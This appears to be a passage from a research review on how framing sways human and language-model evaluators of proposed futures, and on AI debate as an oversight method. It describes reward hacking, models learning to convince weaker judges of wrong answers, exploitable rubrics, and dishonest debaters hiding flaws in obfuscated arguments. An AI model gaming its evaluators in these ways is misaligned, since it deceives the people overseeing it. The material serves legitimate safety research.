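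It might be easier to ask people which facts matter than whether they approve. Andow (2017) tested whether judgements about which facts matter resist framing better than verdicts about particular acts in *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?*, but warned that the results cannot support a strident defence of moral intuition.

### Large numbers and single victims

Agreement between descriptions gives little reassurance if none of them makes people feel the size of a harm. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to stop birds drowning in ponds of waste oil. The average answers were about $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. The answer rose by only about a tenth when the number of birds rose a hundredfold, an effect psychologists call scope neglect. If readers of a hostile description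 reacted to deaths in the same way, the share of the harm that the description conveyed (e in the toy model of hidden harm) would fall by about 99% as the number of deaths rose a hundredfold.

People can give more weight to the number of lives saved when they compare two acts side by side. *Moral preference reversals* reports six studies with 719 participants in total. People who judged one act at a time rated directly killing one person to save many as worse than indirectly killing one person to save a few. The order reversed when people judged the two acts together. A likely reason is that the number of lives saved is hard to evaluate without another number to compare it with.

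Showing each reader only one description prevents the other descriptions from influencing their answer, but it also leaves them with nothing to compare a large number to. The test's designers could give every reader the same reference point, such as the number of people who die of malaria each year, but the choice of reference point is itself a framing.

The identifiable-victim effect is a stronger response to one identified victim than to many. In a 2007 study by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic, people who had just earned $5 gave an average of $2.38 after reading about one hungry girl, and $1.14 after reading statistics about millions. Those who read both gave $1.43, so adding the statistics seemed to weaken the effect of the girl's story. But when Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the study in 2023 with about 1,000 people and hypothetical donations, they found no difference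 between donations for the girl and donations in response to the statistics. They suggest that people may be insensitive to the number of victims.

It is therefore doubtful that designers can make a widespread harm vivid just by adding one victim's story.

### From two sentences to a whole future

It is hard to predict from these experiments how people would judge a future. The two programmes in the disease problem save the same number of people on average, so a small influence can decide the choice. Demaree-Cotton cites evidence that framing effects shrink or disappear when people hold strong attitudes, have a personal stake, or judge something extreme. People probably have weaker views about sharing memories or living without paid work, which would make those views easier for framing to change.

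Most framings of a future also differ in what they mention. Kühberger calls this emphasis framing and separates it from the disease problem, where the two versions are supposed to be equivalent. How often people change their verdict between equivalent wordings is therefore weak evidence of how often an additional fact would reverse their approval.

Dividing a future into parts is also a kind of framing. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices between gambles. Of these, 73% chose a pair that amounts to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the pair that amounts to a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is plainly better. When another 86 people saw the combined gambles, all chose the better one. People who approve of a future's economy, courts and schools separately might likewise reject the combination.

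Most of these experiments compare only two framings, whereas the test may use dozens, and Demaree-Cotton knew of no research on how several framings of a moral case interact. If ten alternative framings each reverse 20% of verdicts independently, only about 11% of verdicts stay the same under all ten, and hardly any future could pass. If the same 20% of people change their minds every time, 80% of verdicts stay the same, and the test would mainly identify readers whose verdicts are easy to change.

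## Experiments with language models as evaluators

Applying the invariance test to many futures would take more readings than people could supply, so language models would probably have to write most of the descriptions and judge them. A model can read each description without remembering the others, so its earlier answers can't influence later ones the way a person's can. But a model's refusal to approve a future is evidence about that future only if the model's verdicts don't also change easily for other reasons.

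### The FRAGILE benchmark

FRAGILE, the set of test cases in *Framing Matters*, comes close to directly measuring whether a model's judgments hold under different descriptions. In each of its 24,070 base cases, a model chooses between two options. Most cases (15,736) are conflicts between a person's roles, such as duties at work and duties to family. Another 6,725 come from US Supreme Court cases, 1,156 are moral dilemmas, and 453 concern medical triage (deciding which patient to treat first). The researchers changed the emphasis on particular values, the time horizon or the vividness, aiming to keep the facts the same, and recorded how often the model's choice flipped. For comparison, they also measured how often it flipped after a plain paraphrase.

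| Change | Three small open models | Same models, plain paraphrase | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value emphasis | 36% to 47% | 18% to 22% | 31% | 41% |
| Time horizon | 23% to 38% | 16% to 23% | 19% | 32% |
| Vividness | 9% to 17% | 11% to 19% | 7% | 16% |

The main results come from small open models, versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Across all three changes, Llama flipped 28.6% of its decisions, Mistral 21.9% and Qwen 32.3%. The paper's headline average is also 28.6%. Changing the value emphasis flipped about twice as many decisions as a paraphrase, while changing the vividness had no more effect than a paraphrase.

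The result for time horizon depends heavily on medical triage, where changing the time horizon flipped between 55% and 79% of the small models' decisions. In the other three domains, Llama and Mistral flipped about as often after a paraphrase as after a change in time horizon. Triage is also the domain where the time horizon is hardest to separate from the facts. If one patient's treatment is described with words like "right now" and the other's with "in the long run", a doctor might reasonably conclude that the first patient's case is more urgent.

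The researchers also wrote each framing to oppose the model's first choice, either by bringing out the values behind the option it had rejected or by making that option more immediate or vivid. The flip rate therefore measures how often one opposing description overturns a choice, much as a hostile description might in the invariance test. A framing picked at random would probably overturn fewer choices. The paraphrases favoured neither option, so some of the gap between framings and paraphrases may exist because the framings were written to oppose the first choice. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found a similar effect of test design in models that judge other models' answers. The judging models' correct verdicts flipped more often than their incorrect ones, largely because most of the cues in the test favoured the worse answer.

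Llama flipped 28% of its decisions when the researchers combined value emphasis with vividness and 31% when they combined it with time horizon, compared with 40% for value emphasis alone in the main experiment. The sets of cases may differ, but these results don't support the assumption that the effects of separate framings add up.

The appendix also covers a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters, which flipped 86% of its decisions. This is hard to interpret, since a model choosing at random would flip only about half. In more than half of those flips, the model's probabilities barely changed, which should happen only when they were nearly even to begin with. The 86% figure may therefore reflect a fault in the measurement. *DeFrame* (2026), which studied social bias under positive and negative wordings, found that larger models were generally less affected by the wording, though not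 in every setting.

### Newer models

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared how 20 models and 360 people chose between gambles for money. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which work through a problem before answering, were nearly unaffected by the order of the options or by whether a gamble was described by its gains or its losses. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 were much more sensitive, even more so than the people. Comparing versions of the same open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for the difference.

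This steadiness does not seem to extend to giving advice. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about decisions in health, finance, careers and consumer rights. They worded each scenario two ways, once with the chance of success and once with the matching chance of failure, and models answered yes, no or uncertain. The answer changed with the wording in 32.4% of cases. The rate was 63% for GPT-4o-mini, 33% for both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 23% for both Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Judging a future is more like giving advice than evaluating a gamble for money, because a model can calculate the gamble's expected payoff, but advice about a career usually has no such answer.

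The answer switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63% of cases. All the other changes were into or out of "uncertain", so their effect on the invariance test depends on whether designers count "uncertain" as approval. Of the 2,153 changes, 1,301 went from "uncertain" when the model read the chance of success to "no" when it read the chance of failure. If only "yes" counts as approval, those 1,301 changes have no effect, and the wording changed the verdict in 11% to 13% of all cases. If "uncertain" also counts, the wording changed the verdict in 20% to 22%.

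Models also give different verdicts when the input stays the same. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), two models compared the same pairs of answers ten times each. The flip rate was about 3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 6% to 8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study of online quarrels, models gave inconsistent verdicts on the same input 4% to 13% of the time, while small edits flipped 7.5% of verdicts, persuasive cues 10.8% and a change of viewpoint 24.3%. Changing the viewpoint may therefore reveal more than dozens of small rewordings, which could mostly add noise.

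A model's consistency on repeated readings of the same text is a poor guide to its stability across different descriptions. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the small model Qwen 3 8B gave almost perfectly consistent verdicts when it compared the same two answers repeatedly in the same order. Swapping the order changed its verdict in 19% of cases on one test and 37% on another. The same swap changed the verdicts of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 in only 2% to 4% of cases, and those of GPT-5.4 in about 11%.

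A model's average accuracy is a poor guide to its consistency across framings. *FramingQA* (2026) tested open models on questions in law, medicine and finance, and found that those with moderate average accuracy could have almost no consistency.

### Attempts to make models steadier

In *Framing Matters*, prompts meant to reduce the effect of framing increased the flip rates. An instruction to evaluate the options objectively raised the rates of the three small models to between 51% and 53%, and asking for reasons before the decision raised Qwen's to 58%. The paper argues that such prompts leave the internal causes of framing sensitivity in place and also change how the model answers the original case. Coin tosses would produce a flip rate of about 50%, so the prompts may have made the choices close to arbitrary without making the models more responsive to framing. The models also had only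 150 tokens, or word fragments, to reason in, so the result is weak evidence about models that reason at length.

Some prompts made matters worse, but a general instruction to rely on values lowered the flip rate when it came in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The rate fell by 8 percentage points for Llama, 10 for Qwen and only 1 for Mistral. Placing the instruction next to the scenario had mixed effects.

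The researchers' own method, VALIGN, also changes the model's internal calculations. As a model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. VALIGN works on the hidden state h about two-thirds of the way through the layers:

1. Ask the model which values it bases its decisions on, and use the resulting hidden state to define a direction, w.
2. Compare hidden states for framed and unframed versions of the same cases, and find the four directions, v₁ to v₄, along which time horizon and vividness change them most.
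3. When the model makes a decision, tell it to step back from how the options are presented. Then push its hidden state towards w, with a strength α, and remove whatever lies along the four framing directions:

h* = h + αw

h′ = h* − (h*·v₁)v₁ − … − (h*·v₄)v₄

The model then decides from h′, which no longer contains information along those four directions. VALIGN cut the overall flip rate from 28.6% to 13.2% for Llama, from 21.9% to 18.2% for Mistral, and from 32.3% to 21.1% for Qwen.

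The steadier decisions were not always more accurate. In medical triage, accuracy rose by 0.2 to 8.2 percentage points. In the role conflicts, VALIGN raised Qwen's accuracy by 16.5 points when the time horizon varied, but lowered Mistral's by 18.8 points, to 42.1%, when the value emphasis varied. Llama became less accurate under all three kinds of framing. The right answer in a role conflict depends on how strong each obligation is, and the researchers suggest that pulling a model towards its own values can interfere with judging this. Removing sensitivity to time is also risky when judging futures, because whether a harm lasts a week or a century should often affect the verdict.

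Stating both the chance of success and the chance of failure can reduce the effect of wording more than telling a model to look past it. Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 of their scenarios in a conversational style and tested three of the models on them. Wording changed the recommendation in 34.2% of cases. This fell to 22.8% when the models were told to look past the wording, and to 6.7% when the scenarios stated both chances, which is about how often the models changed their answers to identical prompts. Zhang and colleagues add that consistent advice can still be inappropriate. Including both figures in every description would make verdicts in the invariance test steadier, but it would also make the descriptions more alike, so each would be less likely to expose a new fault.

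More information about the options helps less reliably. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave models choices like the disease problem and let them read up to four of seven cards about the options. The models had to answer without reasoning first. With no cards, they chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often when the options were worded as losses. Four cards narrowed GPT-4.1's gap from 62 points to 4, but GPT-4o-mini's grew from 60 to 66. Most of the cards gave reasons against the gamble, so what some models read may have led them to choose the safe option more often under either wording. A longer description could likewise make an evaluator's judgments more consistent just by being one-sided.

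### Weaknesses that ordinary checks miss

An evaluator can be biased towards one style of writing without becoming less accurate overall. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* shows this with FrameRef, a dataset of about 190,000 factual claims, each with up to five rewordings. For example, a plain statement about where a musician was born has one rewording that cites a recognised authority and another that calls the musician legendary.

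The researchers first tested whether such rewordings affect people by collecting 2,400 judgements of whether claims were true. Wording affected how often people accepted false claims but had no clear effect on how often they accepted true ones. The effect appeared only among people who said they knew the topic well. These people were more confident than others but worse at rejecting false claims, accepting 66% of them even in the original wording. Choosing readers who feel familiar with a subject may therefore be a poor safeguard.

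The researchers then trained models to judge the claims, but corrected the models less for accepting false claims in one chosen style. With the right settings, this changed which false claims the models accepted but left their overall accuracy and confidence about the same. These small differences grew when accepting one claim led to more claims like it, and largely disappeared when it did not. FrameRef measures belief in facts, so it bears on approval only by analogy. But an AI that proposes futures similar to those already approved would create the same kind of feedback, and could end up exploiting a bias that an accuracy test had missed.

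Telling the evaluator what its verdict will cause can also change the verdict. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, had three models judge whether 1,520 responses were safe, making 18,240 judgements in total. Some prompts added that low scores would lead to the retraining or permanent shutdown of the model under evaluation, or that high scores would lead to its release to millions of users. In 58 of 72 comparisons, the judges were more lenient with the added sentence or unchanged. The largest drop in unsafe verdicts came when a version of DeepSeek-R1 judged borderline harmful responses after reading the sentence about release. It labelled 23.3% of them unsafe, down from 33.1%.

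That judge was the only one of the three whose settings added randomness to its answers, so part of the drop may be noise. The other two judges also became more lenient on borderline responses, by 4 to 7 points. A search for relevant words in 4,560 of the DeepSeek judge's written explanations of its reasoning found no mention of the consequences. Gupta and colleagues conclude that reading a judge's reasoning is not enough to detect this bias. An evaluator in the invariance test might know that its approval will bring about a future, so designers would need to compare its verdicts with and without that knowledge.

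Evaluators usually also follow a rubric, a written guide to what deserves a high score. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) compared six methods of producing rubrics and found that none was best on every measure. The rubrics that led to the most agreement between judges were not the hardest to exploit. Rewriting one set of rubrics to close loopholes cut the success rate of deliberately misleading answers from 46.4% to 36.0%, while agreement between judges barely changed. Agreement is therefore a poor guide to how easily an AI could fool the judges.

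### Reward models under rewording

Errors in an evaluator matter more once an AI learns to exploit them. Developers often train a chatbot to produce answers that score well with a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer. *reWordBench* (2025) tested reward models by changing their inputs in ways that should not affect which answer is better. Even small changes made the models much less accurate, sometimes worse than chance. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which used the same test to evaluate another training method, counts 28 types of change.

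reWordBench then trained reward models to give similar scores to paraphrases. This also made their scores more consistent under other kinds of change. Chatbots trained with these reward models produced the better answer in up to 59% of comparisons with chatbots trained the standard way. Consistency and quality improved together here, unlike in the role conflicts. One possible reason is that paraphrases of an answer deserve the same score. But training an evaluator to give the same score to a flattering description and a hostile one could teach it to ignore a fault that only the hostile one mentions.

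### Training against the minimum or the mean

A chatbot trained for long enough against a reward model can learn to exploit the model's errors, so that its score keeps rising while its answers get worse. This is called over-optimisation, and it resembles the danger that an AI searching for futures with high approval scores will find ones that merely look good. One defence is to train against several reward models and combine their scores. Experiments with this defence test the averaging and worst-case rules by analogy, with different evaluators in place of different framings.

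*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains why taking the minimum of several reward models' scores should be safer than taking the mean. Suppose an answer deserves 0.3, four reward models give it 0.3, and a fifth mistakenly gives it 1.0. The mean is 0.44, so the chatbot gains by exploiting the fifth model, but the minimum is still 0.3. This protection holds as long as at least one model does not overestimate the answer. A third option is to subtract a multiple of the scores' variance from their mean, which approximates a soft minimum when the multiple is small.

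Using several models reduces over-optimisation but does not eliminate it. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that the models in a group often share the same errors. Some of them had learned from data in which the answers people preferred were slightly longer than the ones they rejected. Chatbots trained to maximise the group's mean score then produced answers much longer than the preferred ones. In another task, training quickly made the outputs shorter and removed numbers from them. Using the group's lowest score instead of the mean does not prevent such errors when every model overestimates the same answers.

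Later work continued to use the minimum, sometimes with less computation or in a new setting. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) built several reward models that share most of their parameters. It used the minimum of their scores after finding that this handled the models' uncertainty better than the mean. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compared a new method against the minimum and the variance penalty. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applied the minimum to a training method that learns from people's choices without a separate reward model.

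Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much shared errors limit the benefit of averaging. Suppose J judges make errors of the same typical size, with an average correlation of ρ between them. Averaging their scores is then only as good as averaging this many independent judges:

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten judges reduces error about as much as averaging 1.8 independent ones, and averaging a hundred is equivalent to just under 2. The remaining error does more harm as an AI searches through more candidates. Under certain assumptions, the mean overrates the winning candidate by at most √(2v ln K) in expectation, apart from any constant bias, where v measures the spread of the mean's error and K is the number of candidates. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises this limit by about 41%.

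Judges' scores and the amount of disagreement between them provably cannot reveal an error that all the judges share, just as comparing descriptions of a future cannot expose an error common to all the descriptions. When one model reads fifty descriptions of a future, its errors are probably even more alike than those of separately trained judges.

Detecting a shared error therefore takes evidence from outside the group. A single stronger judge is not enough, because its own mistakes look exactly like an error shared by all the others. Afrin and Shihab suggest two outside checks that work in different ways, such as an exact test of correctness and a judge from outside the group. When evaluating a future, designers could check calculations and individual facts exactly, but not whether the future as a whole deserves approval.

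## Arguments and experiments on pairing a critic with an advocate

Nobody can read every admissible framing of a future, but two opponents could search for the ones that matter most. A critic looks for the framing with the lowest approval score, L, and an advocate looks for the one with the highest, U. If t is the threshold, the rule is:

- if L ≥ t, approve the future;
- if U < t, reject it;
- otherwise, report it as undecided.

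With a threshold of 0.5, three futures might come out like this:

| Future | L | U | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.9 | Approved |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.4 | Rejected |
| Third | 0.3 | 0.8 | Undecided |

The second and third futures both fail the invariance test, but the advocate's score distinguishes them. People reject the second under every description, so an AI can drop it. They approve of the third under some descriptions but not others, so they may want to look into it further. Hurwicz's weighted average of the same two scores would not show this difference.

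The critic can block approval but cannot cause a rejection, because rejection depends only on U. The advocate can only prevent a rejection, not win approval. So however well an AI argues for its own plan, it can get at most an undecided verdict, provided the critic finds the plan's faults and the admissibility rules let the critic describe them.

### Separate and joint presentation

Measuring the interval from L to U requires presenting the critic's and the advocate's descriptions separately, to different readers, who each score the one they see. When the descriptions are presented jointly, one reader sees both, each side answers the other, and the reader gives a single verdict.

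A rebuttal can correct misleading wording. In the country where one agency sets everyone's income, an advocate could answer the word "allowance" by comparing the income to a state pension. If the critic and the advocate are presented separately, the critic's reader never hears the comparison, so L stays low. But a skilled advocate may also explain away a real fault, such as the lack of any appeal to a court.

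The joint score can fall outside the interval. Suppose the critic reports that one agency sets all incomes, and the advocate says that the same people have run it smoothly for 40 years. Each fact may seem tolerable alone, but together they suggest that nobody can remove the people in charge.

For the third future, two debates with different debaters might end with scores of 0.55 and 0.45. A single joint verdict would hide this difference. Designers could run several debates and check whether the verdicts agree, which is essentially the invariance test with debates in place of descriptions.

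### Limited search, unequal skill and bad news

If the critic and the advocate search only some of the framings, the L they find may be too high and the U too low, so the measured interval lies inside the true one. Apart from noise in the scores, an undecided verdict is always correct, because the critic has found a framing below the threshold and the advocate has found one at or above it. Approvals and rejections, however, can be wrong. If one framing in 100 scores below the threshold, a critic who tries 20 at random will miss them all 82% of the time, and one who tries 300 will miss them all 5% of the time.

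Noise has the opposite effect, because it lowers the lowest score and raises the highest. With 100 framings and noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, a future that deserves a score of 0.6 under every framing would get an interval of roughly 0.475 to 0.725 and count as undecided.

When the critic and advocate present separately, a weak critic leads to mistaken approvals and a weak advocate to mistaken rejections. When they present together, a large gap in skill in either direction can decide the verdict. Using copies of one model for both roles gives them equal general ability, but one task may still be harder, since a critic can name a vivid fault in one sentence while an advocate may need a page to explain why people could live with it.

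People also tend to react more strongly to bad news than to equally important good news, which psychologists call negativity bias. Suppose a future would score 0.65 without the critic or the advocate, and each has a fact that should move the score by 0.1. The interval should then be 0.55 to 0.75, which passes. If readers give bad news double weight, L falls to 0.45 and the future becomes undecided. If readers instead see both facts together and the effects add, the score falls from 0.65 to 0.55, and a future that started at 0.55 would fall to 0.45 and fail. So the bias creates undecided verdicts when the facts are presented separately, but can cause rejections when they are presented together. Some of the extra weight may be reasonable, especially when the bad news concerns something irreversible.

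### Debate as a substitute for trust

Designers could avoid some of these problems with a trustworthy critic. In *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?*, Armstrong suggests that an AI devil's advocate could help people avoid terrible worlds if it were trustworthy and corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it. But Armstrong's doubt about trustworthy AI applies here too, because anyone who could build one would probably have solved most of the problem already.

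Debate is meant to avoid the need for that trust by making two AIs compete. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose a zero-sum game in which two AIs answer a question, then take turns making short statements, each trying to convince a human judge that it has said the most true and useful things. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as something to test in each setting.

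In the paper's example, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge's opinion may change with each statement, so the debate should continue until one side has no reply it expects to change the judge's mind. The judge hears only one of many possible lines of argument, but if both debaters argue well, that line is evidence about all the others, much as one game between two strong Go players is evidence of which opening move was better.

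The invariance test has the same structure as a two-turn debate. Irving and colleagues write such a debate as ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), which means that Alice has an answer x to question q that the judge H accepts whatever Bob replies, y. An AI seeking approval needs a future w that the evaluator approves under every description d:

∃w ∀d in D(w): A(w, d) ≥ t.

With a perfect critic, nobody would need to read every description, because a future approved under the description the critic chose would also be approved under all the others. The paper also proves that with more turns and perfect play, a judge who can check only simple claims could settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

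The paper's only experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. A program that saw six pixels of a picture identified the digit 59.4% of the time. When two debaters took turns choosing the pixels, its accuracy rose to 88.9%. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. The debaters could choose which pixels to reveal but could not lie about them. Critics and advocates of a future would need the same restriction, and one purpose of a shared fact sheet is to impose it.

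### Flaws that nobody can find

Tests with human debaters exposed a weakness in the proposal. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that dishonest debaters could often build a long argument for a conclusion that both sides knew was wrong, but neither side could find the mistake. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and think such arguments are possible for every physics question they studied.

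They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody knows its factors. A dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but cannot tell which. The dishonest debater can likewise claim that some step in the proof that the quick test works must be wrong, without being able to say which. The two positions look almost alike to a judge.

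Arguments for a future could easily take this form. Suppose a future stays safe only if 1,000 safeguards all work, and each independently has a 99.9% chance of working. The chance that they all work is 37%. A critic may know this and still be unable to say which safeguard will fail, while the advocate can defend any single one as almost certain to work. A warning that "something here will probably fail" would be accurate, but like the bare warning of an indescribable hellworld, it could be made about any complicated future.

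Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that the critic no longer has to find the flaw:

1. The prover breaks a claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives a probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. The prover picks a claim whose probability seems wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that claim until it is simple enough for a human to judge.

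The prover gains by finding errors in the estimator's probabilities. Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each claim a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true claim, for which the estimate is only 10 percentage points off, so the prover gains little. If the prover hides the flaw again at the next level, the error shrinks to about one point. An argument with a flaw that nobody can locate therefore stops benefiting the prover.

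The proof that an honest prover can win assumes that the prover can answer all the smaller claims correctly and that the argument is stable. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if, whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing. For example, if two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies support it has a ρ of 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority. But if a conclusion requires 100 claims to all be true, ρ is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each could be enough to make the conclusion fail every time.

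Brown-Cohen and colleagues show, without assuming stability, that an estimator needs only moderately more computation than a dishonest prover to resist it. Without stability, the protocol may reject correct arguments, which they regard as erring on the side of safety. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of the main theorem. Applied to futures, the protocol would favour those with several independent safeguards over those that are safe only if every safeguard works. People would still need to judge the simplest claims reliably, and many claims about a future's value may never become simple enough for that.

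### Opposing messages in politics

In 2004, the political scientists Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault objected that framing experiments usually showed each person one side's message, whereas voters in a democracy hear competing ones. They gave some people a single framing of an issue and others two opposing framings. For example, they framed whether to allow a rally by a group with extreme views as a matter of free speech, public safety, or both. People who saw both framings were more likely to choose the position that matched their general values.

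Dennis Chong and James Druckman showed in 2007 that the quality of the messages also matters. They asked people how persuasive they found various framings, then chose a strong and a weak one for each side. For a proposal to limit urban growth, the strong framings were the protection of open space and the economic cost of the limits. When people saw both strong framings, the effects roughly cancelled out. A strong framing had more influence than a weak one even when people saw the weak one more than once, and a weak framing sometimes backfired when people also saw a strong one from the other side.

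In *Real, but Limited*, Amsalem and Zoizner (2022) combined 138 experiments on political framing and concluded that its effects are genuine but limited.

These results favour presenting the two sides together when they are well matched, since readers can then rely on their own values. But people already have values and opinions about free speech and urban growth. If two strong descriptions of an unfamiliar future cancel out, readers may have no earlier opinion to return to. In Chong and Druckman's study, a strong framing was one people found persuasive, so the stronger side did not necessarily have the better reasons.

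### Early debates with hidden texts

In experiments from 2022, one- and two-turn debates did not significantly help people answer questions about short stories. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found that longer debates between people did help when the judge could not read the story but the debaters could quote from it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) lists the explanations given for the difference: the later debates ran until the judge chose to stop, the judge could ask questions, and the debaters knew much more than the judge.

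The advantage shrinks when judges can read the text themselves, so part of it probably came from debaters finding relevant passages. The hidden-text experiments are a closer comparison, because an evaluator cannot inspect a whole future either. But statements about a future are usually predictions, which can't be checked the way a quotation can be checked against a story.

### Debates between models, judged by people

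In Rahman, Issaka and colleagues' *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptics, judged claims about it. In some sessions two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides, and in others a single copy argued for a side chosen at random. Carro, Mester and colleagues ran a similar comparison in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), as part of a set of experiments with 507 people. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments.

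| Experiment | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2%, 70.1% | 61.4%, 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | 41.3%, 57.6% | 51.3%, 48.8% |

In the second experiment, the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its improvement may be a return towards the average. Both experiments still favour debate over a single adviser. The danger of a single adviser was clearest in the COVID-19 study, where only 49% of judges who began with the right answer kept it when the adviser argued for the wrong one.

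The 2026 experiments also tested ways of combining several judges. When judges voted after the debate, with more confident judges given more weight, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other afterwards did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. In panels of three copies of the same model, the only judge with the right answer abandoned it more often (25.8%) than the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it (17.7%). If several readers judge a future after a debate, designers should probably collect their verdicts before letting them talk.

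Confidence could help decide when to report a future as undecided. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61.3% of judgements were accurate after the debate, compared with 74.0% of those made with confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Raising the cut-off to 85 increased accuracy only to 75.0%, and just 27.6% of judgements met it.

### Debates judged by weaker models

Carro and colleagues found no consistent benefit from debate when models acted as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a particular belief about each topic, debate made judges with true beliefs slightly more accurate and judges with false beliefs less accurate. Hearing both sides may therefore reinforce what an evaluator already believes.

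In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that a critic helped a judge assess solutions when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of repeating them. The models solved programming problems and visual puzzles, and the critic could agree or disagree with each solution. In three of five pairings of models, both conditions held and the critic improved the judge's performance by 7 to 16 percentage points on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. Most of the gain came from rejecting more wrong solutions, without a matching rise in rejections of right ones.

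Almost all of this benefit came from the critic's first statement, and rebuttals made no measurable difference. If the same were true of futures, designers could show readers a description and one independent critique instead of a longer debate. But a programmer can often confirm an objection by running the code, so the advocate's reply adds little. Replies may matter more for objections that can't be tested this way, such as that people in a future would feel like children on an allowance.

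Training changes the debaters, so their skills may become unequal even if they start equal. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker judge model's verdicts as its reward. Without a critic, the model learned to convince the judge of wrong answers, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the model's best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

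This worked only after the researchers limited the length of the critiques. In early runs without a limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every problem, because the judge favoured long texts. Limits of up to 150 words corrected this, though Kenton and colleagues note that they also stop the critic from explaining subtle points. A critic of futures could similarly learn to push L below the threshold every time, which would make L useless for telling good futures from bad. A word limit would reduce this problem, but it might exclude the faults that are hardest to explain.

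### Questions without a correct answer

All these model experiments measured success against a known answer, so the researchers could tell whether a judge who switched from "false" to "true" had corrected a mistake or made one. There is no such answer when a debate moves someone from refusing a future to approving it. The results therefore apply best to factual disputes within the debate, such as whether a court can review the agency's decisions or how many people would lose their jobs. They are much weaker evidence about whether the evaluator gives those facts the right weight.

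*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the case of approving a future. The researchers started with 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions of opinion, and kept the 145 on which all four debating models held the same position when the question was paraphrased. The models then debated each other in front of a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

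The debaters' skill and the order in which they spoke both affected who won. OpenAI's o3 won more than 70% of its debates when both sides wrote their statements at the same time. When the debaters took turns, the judge favoured whoever spoke second in nearly every pairing. Designers can avoid this advantage by having both sides write at the same time and showing the judge the two statements in both orders.

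The judge chose the same side of a question in about 85% of debates, whoever was arguing, and in 78% of sessions with a single adviser. One side could usually have had better reasons, but the researchers suspect that the judge's prior beliefs played a large part. The experiment cannot separate these explanations without a correct answer to compare against. A narrow range of verdicts on a future would be ambiguous in the same way.

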